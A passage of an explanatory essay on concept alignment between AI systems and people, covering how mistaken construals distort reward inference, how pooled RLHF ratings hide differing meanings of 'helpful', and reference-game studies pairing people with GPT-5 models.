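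A common reply to both puzzles is that real learners don't start from nothing. The linguist and the speaker both see a rabbit as a single thing that moves together, and both have more reason to care about animals than about their attached parts. They share an inductive bias, which is a tendency to prefer some of the rules that fit the evidence over others. This shared bias explains why people so often guess each other's meaning from a few examples, though it doesn't prove that "rabbit" is the right translation.

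Shared assumptions can replace feedback. In a variant of the Alice example, Lang and Forré leave out the scary story, so the agent can no longer tell from her ratings whether she likes to be frightened. If the agent assumes that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, three stories are enough. But if that assumption is false for Alice, the agent will be confidently wrong and unable to detect the error from her three ratings.

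Whether the fourth premise holds for an AI agent therefore depends on how far its biases resemble the user's. The image classifier that relied on snow to recognise wolves and the agent in Kangaroo both had biases that no person would share. Models that learn from large amounts of human writing and pictures are more promising. Lang and Forré cite several studies in which researchers could read human concepts out of such models with a linear translation. A robot built on one of these models may start with something close to the concept "fragile", and a few corrections could then be enough to direct it to that concept.

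Even if the robot can represent the user's concept, it still has to distinguish that concept from others that fit the same corrections. Human biases only partly narrow the options, because people differ in what they mean by common nouns. A robot that starts with an ordinary concept of fragility may still have to find out whether this user's concept includes her enamel bowl.

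## When the person plans with a simpler picture than the agent assumes

In the kitchen examples so far, the robot's concepts were too simple to capture what the user wanted. A robot can also go wrong because it takes more of the situation into account than the user did when she acted. Suppose she shows it how to bring glasses from the kitchen to the dining room. She goes the long way, through the hall, because she thinks the serving hatch between the two rooms is stuck. If the robot knows the hatch opens and assumes she knows it too, it will conclude that she prefers to go through the hall.

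Psychologists use the term "construal" for the simplified picture a person plans with. The user's construal groups the hatch with the walls, so it works like a coarse task concept, and the hatch is a separating case. But the construal may last only as long as the errand. She knows what a hatch is, and she would plan differently if someone opened it in front of her.

### How people simplify a task

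Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people choose construals by weighing two things:

value of a construal = how well the resulting plan works in reality − number of things the construal includes

In one example, someone moving a coffee table thinks about how the table will slide but leaves out the couch, and she backs into the couch. The plan looked fine in her simpler picture of the room, but its value depends on how it turns out in the actual room.

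They tested this with mazes in which every obstacle was in plain view, and found that people still left some obstacles out when planning. In one experiment, 161 people steered a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles each, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They gave higher ratings to the obstacles that the formula predicted they would include. In another experiment, 78 people said which of two obstacles had been in the maze they had just finished. The formula predicted which obstacles people remembered, even though some that affected the choice of route lay far from the best path.

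People can also keep using a construal after it stops being useful. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (Ho, Cohen and Griffiths, 2023) reports two online studies, with 377 and 294 adults, on mazes whose blocks had notches. As Mark Ho explains in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the notches were no help at first, and people treated each block as solid. He compares this with walking through a city, where people usually do well to treat a building as one large obstacle rather than a network of rooms and corridors. When the notches became shortcuts in later mazes, people tended to keep ignoring them, which Ho attributes to the effort of switching to a new way of seeing a problem.

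Researchers still dispute how people arrive at their construals. A person using the formula to find the best one would first have to plan with everything included, which takes more work than the simplification saves. In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) suggest instead that people imagine a route and add an object only when the route is about to run into it. They reanalysed Ho and colleagues' data. In two experiments where people had to uncover obstacles with the mouse, the just-in-time model's predictions correlated with people's behaviour at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the formula. In a memory experiment, the two accounts did almost equally well.

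An obstacle's location also affects how aware of it people are when they plan. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, Shea and Fleming, 2025) found that people were more aware of an obstacle when they were aware of the ones next to it, and that the strength of this effect varied considerably between individuals. To reconstruct a user's construal, an agent therefore has to consider where she was looking as well as what would have been useful to her.

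### The bakery in the courtyard

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, by Rane and colleagues, studies how construals affect reward inference. In its example, a woman walks through a city to get coffee. She much prefers a small bakery to a fast-food restaurant and will go to the bakery, however far it is, if she thinks she can get there. But the bakery is in a courtyard enclosed by buildings. Some are unlocked and she could walk through them, but she assumes they are all locked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who knows about the unlocked doors and thinks she does too will infer that she prefers fast food.

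The ordinary way to infer a reward from a path uses Bayes' rule:

P(reward | path) ∝ P(path | reward, true map) × P(reward)

The last term is how plausible the reward was before the observer saw anything. The term before it is the probability that someone with that reward would take this path if she planned with the true map. The observer computes this probability by applying the noisy-choice model to each step and multiplying the results.

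This method can be useful even though people rarely know the whole map. Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

Rane and colleagues replace the true map with the map the person may have had in mind, and infer both unknowns together:

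P(reward, construal | path) ∝ P(path | reward, construal) × P(reward, construal)

The observer now assigns a probability to each pair of a preference and a belief, such as "prefers the bakery and thinks the buildings are locked". To find the probability that she prefers the bakery, it adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that include this preference.

Suppose the observer watches three walks. On the first, the bakery has a door on the street, and the woman goes there. On the other two, the bakery is inside the courtyard, and she goes to the fast-food restaurant. Assume she picks her favourite 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both, and that all four pairs are equally plausible before the first walk.

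| Preference and construal | Walk 1, to the bakery | Walks 2 and 3, to fast food | All three walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery, knows the doors are open | 0.95 | 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Fast food, knows the doors are open | 0.05 | 0.95 × 0.95 | 0.045 |
| Bakery, thinks the doors are locked | 0.95 | 1 × 1 | 0.95 |
| Fast food, thinks the doors are locked | 0.05 | 1 × 1 | 0.05 |

An observer who uses the true map considers only the first two rows and becomes 95% sure that she prefers fast food. An observer who considers all four rows becomes 91% sure that she prefers the bakery, because if she thinks the courtyard is closed, she had no choice on the second and third walks.

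The simulation by Rane and colleagues has the same structure. Square blocks on a grid represent the buildings, notches in the blocks represent the unlocked ones, and a pink and a yellow square represent the bakery and the restaurant. Simulated walkers either used the notches or ignored them, and preferred either pink or yellow. Each of the four kinds of walker crossed three mazes. In the hard case, the walker preferred pink but ignored the notches, so she reached pink in only one maze. The reward-only model inferred with confidence that she preferred yellow, while the joint model inferred her preference correctly. For walkers who used the notches, the two models did about equally well.

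A more flexible reward function would not necessarily have fixed the reward-only model. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who tended to overlook ice on the road. They gave ordinary reward inference the true rewards for reaching the goal and for hitting things, and let it fit a bonus for driving on ice, as well as the driver's randomness and patience. The best fit was still a driver who behaved much more randomly and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the fitted one crossed the first and mostly avoided the second. In this simulation, no bonus for driving on ice reproduced the effect of overlooking it.

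### One hundred observers

Rane and colleagues also showed 100 people replays of all four walkers' paths and asked them to judge whether each walker realised that she could pass through notches, and whether she preferred pink to yellow. In three of the cases, 98% or 99% inferred the preference correctly. In the hard case, 70% did, which is well above chance, but the other 30 people made the same mistake as the reward-only model.

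People had help that an observer in a real city would lack. The instructions told them that walkers might not notice the notches, and that each walker would always pick her preferred colour if she thought she could reach it. Given this rule, the walker's choice of pink in the first maze of the hard case nearly reveals the answer. The experiment shows that most people can reason about a construal once someone has pointed it out, but not how often they would think of it themselves. The survey respondents who never wondered what "smoking" meant suggest that they often wouldn't.

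The comparison between the models is weaker evidence. People's judgements about the reward correlated at 0.970 with the joint model's and at 0.757 with the reward-only model's, but each correlation is calculated from only four points, one for each kind of walker. A standard 95% interval around 0.757 therefore runs from about −0.75 to 0.99, which includes 0.970. The reward-only model's confident mistake in the hard case is more informative than either correlation.

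The joint model also had only two construals to choose from, and the simulated walkers used the same two. Its success shows that the inference works when the list of construals includes the right one. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless more features and that a hard-coded list like theirs would be insufficient. An agent that has never considered that someone might think a hatch is stuck has the same problem as the robot whose hypothesis space lacks the user's goal.

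### What the performance bound adds

Rane and colleagues support their argument with a theorem by Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. It limits how much an agent can lose by ignoring the construal:

performance gap ≤ γ × R / (1 − γ)² × d

Here γ is the discount, or how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, and R is the size of the largest reward available in a single step. The mismatch, d, measures how much the construed map differs from the true one. For each position and move, we add up the differences between the true and believed probabilities of every possible next position, and d is the largest of these sums.

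With a discount of 0.9 and a largest reward of 1, the multiplier is 0.9 / 0.01, or 90. Suppose the woman thinks a door sticks 5% of the time when it always opens. Her probabilities of getting through and of staying where she is are each off by 0.05, so d is 0.1 and the gap is at most 9. Total rewards can range from −10 to 10, so the gap could otherwise be as large as 20.

Once d passes about 0.22, however, the bound exceeds 20 and adds nothing to what the range of rewards already implies. When someone mistakes a passage for a wall, d is 2 and the bound is 180, because she would certainly get through in reality but would certainly stay put in her construal. The bound is therefore uninformative in the case that Rane and colleagues use it for.

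Viano and colleagues call the bound tight, but their example only partly supports this. The gap in it is γ / (1 − γ) × d, or 18 when γ is 0.9 and d is 2. This loss grows in proportion to the mismatch, d, but is only a tenth of what the bound allows. In the expert's world every action leads to a bad place, so she ends up there. The learner could reach a good place in its own world, but it copies where she went and loses nearly as much as it could.

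The theorem also makes a slightly different comparison. In Viano and colleagues' setting, one learner receives demonstrations from an expert in its own world, and the other from an expert in a different world. In Rane and colleagues' setting, both learners see the same path but interpret it differently. The bound carries over only if modelling the construal makes up for the whole mismatch.

So the argument for walls and passages rests on the simulation. The simulation shows what each model inferred about the walker's preference, but not how much a wrong inference would harm her. If an agent with the wrong answer starts to fetch her coffee from the fast-food restaurant every morning, she is worse off each day, but she loses nothing if it only opens the restaurant's door when she arrives.

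Viano and colleagues offer a different remedy that does not require a list of construals. They train the learner against an opponent that takes over some of its moves, so that the learner does reasonably well in a range of worlds. In their grid worlds, this worked better than the standard method when the mismatch was large, and sometimes slightly worse when it was small.

### One path, several explanations

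Even with a fixed map, many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, which Rawat and Rust describe as a basic problem for economists and machine-learning researchers. An observer who also allows for different construals has more explanations to choose from. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) showed 31 people the path of a man who set off towards a vegetarian café but ended up in a doughnut shop, although another doughnut shop was closer to where he started. Some thought he didn't know about the closer shop, some that he preferred the one he went to, and some that he had meant to go to the café but gave in to temptation.

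Repeating the same observation may not help. Suppose the observer in the bakery example sees only one courtyard walk, which ends at the restaurant. By the same calculation, the probability that the woman prefers the bakery is 35%. After a hundred such walks, it is back to its initial 50%. The observer is now almost certain that she thinks the doors are locked, since otherwise she would have gone to the bakery at least occasionally. But if she thinks they are locked, the observer can't tell from her walks which place she prefers.

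A single walk past a bakery with a street door does reveal whether she wants to go there. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which deals only with rewards, draws a similar distinction in general terms. Some ambiguity remains whatever one observes, but when two rewards lead to the same behaviour in one environment, an experimenter who can choose new environments, for instance by rearranging a maze, can tell them apart. To learn about her construal, the observer needs a different test, such as an errand on which an unlocked building would be a shortcut to somewhere she certainly wants to go.

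In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first watch a person do tasks whose goals they know, infer what she believes about the effects of her actions, and then use those beliefs to interpret tasks whose goals they don't know. One known task is too few, because the observer could explain anything she does by supposing that she expects every action to lead straight to the goal. In a simulation, a method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage approach. Joint inference may therefore do poorly when there are more than two construals to choose from.

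The result also depends on the observer's starting probabilities. In the table, the observer started with a 50% probability that the woman believed the doors were locked. If it had started with only 1%, the same three walks would have left it 79% sure that she preferred fast food. An agent that considers ignorance possible but very unlikely can still mistake it for preference.

Some construals barely show in behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits of attention and tried to recover the habits from their driving. This worked fairly well for ice and traffic cones but less well for parked cars, because hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that drivers attended to parked cars whatever their habits. The researchers knew the drivers' rewards, and they left inferring rewards and habits together to future work.

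The opposite mistake is also possible. The woman may know that a building is unlocked and still refuse to walk through it because people live there. Her walks would look exactly like those of someone who thinks the doors are locked. The joint model of Rane and colleagues leaves out this explanation because its rewards concern only the two goals, so it would wrongly infer that she doesn't know the building is unlocked. No walk of the kind it observes could correct this error, but telling her that the door is open and seeing whether she uses it probably could.

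### Which choice should the agent serve?

Suppose the agent is right that the woman prefers the bakery but doesn't know how to get in. It could help her reach the restaurant, which she chose, or take her to the bakery, which she would choose if she knew how to get in.

A study by Reddy and colleagues supports acting on the fuller picture in some cases. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They acted as though the game ran more slowly than it did, and often crashed. The software estimated this slower game from their play, worked out where each command would have taken the craft in it, and chose whatever command would take the craft there in the real game. With this help, players crashed less and landed successfully more often. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25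 on a seven-point scale, so they do not seem to have felt overruled.

But everyone in that study wanted to land between the flags, and the only mistakes were about how to get there. The case for correcting people weakens when the agent also has to guess what they want. Evans and colleagues showed 50 people a figure who chose a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. Their model gave a 59% probability that he really preferred the café and had been giving in to temptation. Of the participants, 54% (±7 points) agreed, which is compatible with an even split. An agent that steered him away from doughnuts on this evidence would be overruling him on a guess only slightly better than chance.

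The person may also want a simpler picture. If she is in a hurry, she may choose an easy walk to an adequate coffee over a complicated route to a better one. The formula of Ho and colleagues penalizes added detail, and an agent that considers only the quality of the coffee ignores that penalty.

In most cases the agent can avoid choosing between the two by telling her that the building is open. If she didn't know, she can go to the bakery. If she doesn't want to walk through other people's buildings, she can say so, and the agent learns something it couldn't have learned from her path. Giving information also suits one of Rane and colleagues' real-life examples, in which people don't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible. They need the information, though some may still decide against applying. In another of their examples, a driver starts to change lanes without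 seeing the car in the blind spot. There is no time to tell the driver, so the braking system should act on what the driver would want after seeing the car.

An agent that learns from her behaviour has another reason to keep her preference separate from her construal, which is that the construal may change. She may discover the unlocked door next week, or the kitchen user may find that the hatch opens. If the agent has stored "prefers fast food" or "likes the hall", it will keep acting on a picture that the person no longer has.

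## When raters mean different things by the same word

In the examples so far, each agent learned from one person, but the developers of a language model combine feedback from hundreds or thousands of raters. A rater typically sees a question with two answers and picks the more "helpful" or more "harmless" one. Two raters who mean different things by "helpful" may never find out, because they work separately and nobody asks them what they meant.

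In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score and applies the noisy-choice formula with two options and beta set to 1, a special case called the Bradley-Terry model. The formula leaves out who the rater was and how she understood the question. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. It can include which question the rater was asked. One Anthropic dataset has comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness, and developers may train a single score on both.

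### One score for two concepts

To illustrate how raters disagree about length, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses two answers to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other takes 53 words to say that it depends on the person's taste.

Suppose that 60% of raters take "helpful" to mean complete and 40% take it to mean brief. They compare a long, complete answer with a brief one, and all of them choose correctly by their own concept. The long answer gets 60% of the votes, so the reward model scores it about 0.4 points higher. It would learn the same gap from raters who shared one concept but split 60/40 because they found it hard to tell which answer was better. A language model that maximises the score will give everyone the long answer, which 40% of the raters consider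 less helpful.

Adding a third answer can change which one wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled score ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each option beats the others on average. Suppose the third answer is rambling, longer than the short answer but less informative. Raters who want completeness rank the answers long, short, rambling. Those who want brevity rank them short, rambling, long.

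| Answer | Beats the long one | Beats the short one | Beats the rambling one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Short | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The short answer now gets the highest score, although no rater has changed her mind or made a mistake and 60% still prefer the long answer to it. The fitted formula predicts that raters will pick the short answer over the long one 58% of the time.

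The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that real reward models are trained on few comparisons and have to generalise across questions, which obscures the voting rule.

Developers often simplify the data further by keeping only the majority's choice, so a 60% vote counts the same as a unanimous one. Zhang and colleagues found conflicting preferences in 39% of the comparisons in one dataset and 24% in another. Length played a part in 38% and 44% of the conflicts they examined, while errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24%. Yet standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly in contested pairs as in pairs on which raters agreed, even when the researchers trained them on every individual choice instead of only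 the majority's.

### Three conditions for a valid rating

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check what raters' responses measure before combining them. They name three conditions: raters must share an understanding of the construct (the quality they are judging), they must have stable attitudes towards it, and the question must capture those attitudes without distorting them. The necklace raters have stable attitudes and express them accurately in their choices, but they understand "helpful" differently.

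Most of the paper's evidence concerns whether each rater's scores are stable. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, the same person's scores for two nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of 683 pairs. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a collection of harm ratings, the figure was 36% of 673 pairs of similar prompts. One PRISM rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. One PluriHarms rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

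Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater gave different scores to identical exchanges. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, where the rater had no real preference, and 14 as preferences the rater had constructed on the spot. They based this classification partly on the content, since there is little to have a preference about in a greeting. Their finding that all the inconsistent scores for generic content were non-attitudes therefore follows largely from how they defined the category.

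Inconsistency also affected the pooled result rather than simply cancelling out. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. These results don't show which verdicts were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

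Ghafouri and colleagues propose that developers repeat some questions later, reword others, vary the order of the answers and compare a rater's judgements across related items. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean brief would pass all these checks. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limit, giving the example of raters who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. To find such differences, they recommend interviewing raters about how they interpret the criterion, or testing statistically whether a question works differently in different groups.

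Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a 2026 report by a company that recruits study participants, analysed about 50,000 choices between chatbots. Answers to the rating questions were related to each other in the same way across countries, age groups and ethnicities, and demographics explained only about 1% of the variation in how people judged. But individuals had recognisable styles, such as deciding on a single criterion, and on average they reused the same style 2.7 times as often as chance would predict. If concepts also vary from person to person within each group, comparing groups won't reveal it.

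### Several acceptable answers

Raters can also have good reasons to accept different answers. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. "1957" is correct for the Federation of Malaya, while "1963" refers to the formation of Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore.

Twenty Malaysian participants were given questions about contested local matters such as language, religion and work, each with three AI-written answers. They marked each answer as acceptable or not and briefly explained why, but did not have to choose the best one. Three people judged each of the 107 questions, producing 321 sets of judgements.

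For 79% of the questions, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority of the three raters, so a system that kept only the top answer would discard one that most raters accepted. In 70% of the sets of judgements, the participant accepted more than one answer, which a forced choice would have hidden.

The 79% is weaker evidence of valid disagreement than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If each judgement had been an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more answers that a majority accepted. The figure therefore mainly shows that participants were willing to accept most answers.

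The written reasons are more informative. For a question about a village proverb, all three raters accepted a practical answer, and two also accepted one that read the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult. Chua and colleagues selected such cases as illustrations, so the cases show that a discarded answer can reflect a coherent interpretation, but not how often this happens. Letting raters accept more than one answer would also help with the necklace question. If most raters who want completeness also accept the short answer, pooling does less harm than the 60–40 split suggests.

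### Which features drive raters' choices

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for features that predict raters' choices in seven datasets. They trained a small network to describe the differences between each pair of answers with a few features, and had a language model name the features. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

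On LMArena, a site where the public compares chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points. In the Anthropic dataset, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Jokes helped answers on Reddit but hurt them in the Anthropic data. Developers who mix such datasets may therefore be combining opposite preferences into one score.

A reward model can also learn the wrong concept when raters choose consistently. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points, although 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues think the raters objected because sustainability was irrelevant to those questions. A reward model might instead learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even when it is relevant.

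Averages can also hide disagreement among raters. In the Prolific data, longer answers won about as often as shorter ones, while the comments included both praise for depth and complaints about "walls of text". Length may matter little to anyone, or two groups with opposite preferences may cancel each other out in the average.

These are correlations, so the features may not be what the raters had in mind. But where raters explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four features the method picked for that pair, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen features.

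### Concepts, values and noise

One question in *Diverging Preferences* asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer lists some, and the other says physical discipline is not acceptable. Three raters might prefer the list for different reasons.

| Why the rater prefers the list | Same choice a week later? | Calls the list harmful when asked only about harm? |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't count a light tap as harm | Yes | No |
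| She counts it as harm but thinks the owner deserves an answer | Yes | Yes |
| She clicked without reading | About half the time | Unpredictable |

All three raters give the same label. Compared with someone who rejects the list as harmful, the first has a different concept of harm, the second has different values, and the third's label is noise. Repeating the comparison helps identify noise, and asking separately about harm helps distinguish a different concept from different values. Asking about cases where concepts of harm may differ, such as a squirt of water or a firm grip on the collar, would then show what a rater counts as harm. Prolific has not yet repeated its comparisons with the same people, so it can't tell how much of the variation its models don't predict is noise.

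Background data can't replace these questions. *PluriHarms* reports that people with more exposure to online toxicity tended to give higher harm ratings. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement among raters, would count this as systematic variation, which a model can learn, rather than random variation. But the correlation doesn't show whether these raters have a broader concept of harm or share the usual concept and object to harm more strongly.

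Raters' reasons are more direct evidence of what they mean than their choices are. OpenAI asked people in 19 countries to judge answers and justify their judgements, in their native language if they wished. In later work, OpenAI had participants rate six criteria for each question from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and let them add their own. These ratings could show that two people who chose the same answer valued different things in it. But a reason like "it was more helpful" doesn't explain a choice when raters mean different things by "helpful".

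### Guidelines and written principles

A developer could settle the necklace dispute with a guideline that defines "helpful" as complete. Careful raters would then all choose the long answer, but 40% of them would be applying a definition that doesn't match their own concept. Agreement on labels would be enough in a survey, but the users of an assistant decide for themselves what helps them, and the data would no longer show that many of them want brevity.

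Even getting raters to agree on labels is hard when the rules are general. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and had five AI models judge whether answers from real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

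Rewording can reduce such disagreement. He and colleagues had a model revise five contested rules, then tested the revisions on an AI judge that applied 12 methods of interpretation. Disagreement fell to nearly zero. One rule originally required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the new version only required them not to "promote or condone" it. A neutral account of medieval torture might break the original rule but satisfy the revised one. Most human reviewers saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgements need not match what the rule's author intended.

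Longer documents leave room for interpretation too. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three AI judges OpenAI's entire Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave, and had them assess answers to questions that set two values against each other. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time, and agreement among all three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement arose because the judges read the principles differently. Human raters may agree more often, especially on ordinary questions.

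*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) explains that principles settle a comparison only when they all favour the same answer. If they conflict, or don't favour either answer, the rater has to decide. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), each such choice is an act of interpretation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes supplementing principles with human decisions on concrete cases from different contexts and cultures. This could bring raters' concepts closer if the examples include separating cases. To check, a developer would need to see whether raters also agree on cases the examples don't cover.

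### Personalised models and discussion

A personalised model learns to score answers separately for each person, so it can give the long necklace answer to some users and the short one to others. The raters' concepts still differ, but this doesn't matter if the model learns each user's own. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend personalisation for differences in values and a better question for differences in interpretation. That makes sense when everyone has to apply one definition of harm, but less sense when each user can decide what counts as helpful.

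A personalised model still learns from labels, which may not reveal why a user chose an answer. A user who has chosen the long answer ten times may want completeness or just length, and only offering a short answer that covers everything would show which. Gains from personalisation have also been small so far. Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of Community Alignment raters, unlike the majority, preferred paragraphs to lists. When they fitted this one preference separately for each rater, using up to 16 conversations, a standard measure of prediction quality rose by at most 1.1%. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. Developers can use a wide range as a sign that a single score hides a conflict, but it doesn't identify the cause.

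Discussion is the remedy most likely to align raters' concepts, judging by the maze game, in which partners came to share whole schemes for describing positions. Two necklace raters might discover that one had imagined a reader in a hurry and the other a reader who didn't know where to start. But one might simply give in, which would align only their labels. Having each rate new answers alone afterwards would help show whether their concepts had aligned too. Even if they had, this would cover only the raters who took part, and the users who later receive the model's answers would still have their own ideas of what "helpful" means.

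## Whether current AI systems settle on shared descriptions with people

A user could also work out with the AI system what "helpful" or "fragile" means, much as partners in a reference game work out a name for a tangram. Several research groups have tested whether this happens with large language models that accept pictures as well as text. The models played the director, the matcher or both. Pairs of models do well in some experiments and badly in others. Person-model pairs have mostly done badly, except when researchers trained the model for the game.

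### Fifty turns with GPT-5

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs play a game with ten tangrams. On each turn, the software marked one figure for the director, who typed a single description, and the matcher picked a figure without replying. Both then saw the correct figure and the matcher's pick. The partners swapped roles after every turn and played 50 turns, so each figure came up five times.

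Some pairs consisted of two students, some of a student and OpenAI's GPT-5, and some of two copies of GPT-5. Nobody told the 109 students whether their partner was human. GPT-5 received the same instructions as the students, and its reasoning effort (how much it works through a problem before answering) was set to low.

| Pair | Accuracy, first to last block of ten | Words per description, first to last block | Word overlap in the last block |
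|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | About twice as high as for two people |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | About 30 in the last block | 0.30 |

Word overlap compares a pair's description of a figure with its previous description of the same figure. It is the number of distinct words that appear in both descriptions, divided by the number of distinct words across the two. Mixed and human pairs both started with an overlap of roughly 0.23, but the mixed pairs later had less overlap than the human pairs.

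The copies of GPT-5 came to match figures from each other's descriptions almost perfectly, but their descriptions did not get shorter. They also described the figures differently from people. Jones and colleagues had a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, sort the descriptions into analogies, such as "the ice skater", and geometric descriptions in terms of triangles and squares. In pairs of people, 68% of descriptions were analogies and 12% were geometric. In pairs of GPT-5 copies, 5% were analogies, 38% were geometric and 57% mixed the two.

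After a correct choice, people tended to keep more of the words that had just worked. GPT-5 also did this when directing another copy of itself, but not detectably when directing a person. People wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other. Both patterns would slow the shortening of messages that occurs in human pairs.

### A prompt that fixes the length

GPT-5's long geometric descriptions might have been the whole problem, so Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 142 people, to try to remove them. They gave one version of GPT-5 extra instructions to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. For example, it might first describe a figure as "leaping dancer" and add details of the head, arm and leg, then by the end say only "leaping dancer".

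As intended, the new instructions made descriptions in the mixed pairs no longer than those in human pairs, and 53% were analogies. GPT-5 also kept more of its wording after a success. Mixed pairs were somewhat more accurate than with the original prompt, but they were still far less accurate than human pairs and reused fewer words. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions understood each other very well and were as brief as people.

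The style of the descriptions therefore can't explain the whole gap. The person was the director in half of the turns, and instructions about how GPT-5 should write do little to help it understand what someone else writes.

People also found it hard to tell that this partner was a machine. Of those who played with it, 59% thought it was human, which is no better than guessing, compared with 84% of those whose partner was human. A user may take an agent's brief, natural replies as a sign that it understands her, but in this experiment the prompt improved the agent's replies much more than its understanding.

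### Twelve baskets and free conversation

The students and GPT-5 could not ask each other anything, although people in the original tangram game had settled on descriptions largely through questions and replacements. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) allowed both. The director saw 12 baskets in a certain order and described them one by one. The matcher had to pick out the same baskets from a larger set and put them in that order, and both players could type as many messages as they liked. They played four rounds in the same roles. The AI system was GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off so that it would reply as promptly as a person.

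The experiment covered all four combinations, with 89 pairs in total.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Change in accuracy over four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | Rose from 80% to over 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | Fell from 92% to 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | Started at 85% and fell by about 15 points per round |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Started lowest of all and did not improve |

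Only the human pairs improved. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket by the third round. When people directed GPT-5.2, they shortened their descriptions over the rounds, but these pairs still exchanged far more words than any others, partly because GPT-5.2 kept asking for confirmation. In one game, the director called a basket the front-facing rabbit with red eyes. GPT-5.2 asked whether it had little feet, and the director started using that detail. By the last round she wrote only "the front facing rabbit with feet", but GPT-5.2 mentioned the red eyes again when it confirmed.

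The pairs with GPT-5.2 as director and a person as matcher did worst by the end. In the later rounds, GPT-5.2 added new details to descriptions that had already worked. It also sometimes lost track of which basket to describe. One matcher had twice found a dark-handled basket after many questions. In the third round, GPT-5.2 described a basket shaped like a cat's head instead, and she put it in the dark-handled basket's position. In the fourth, it described a basket she had already placed. When she pointed this out, GPT-5.2 told her the placement was correct.

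### Why pairs of models improved in one game and declined in the other

The two studies agree about mixed pairs but not about pairs of models. They used similar models in quite different games.

| | Jones and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Swapped every turn | Fixed |
| Matcher's replies | None | Unlimited |
| Feedback | The right answer after every figure | After each round of 12 |
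| Finding the next item | The software marked it | The director kept track of the order |
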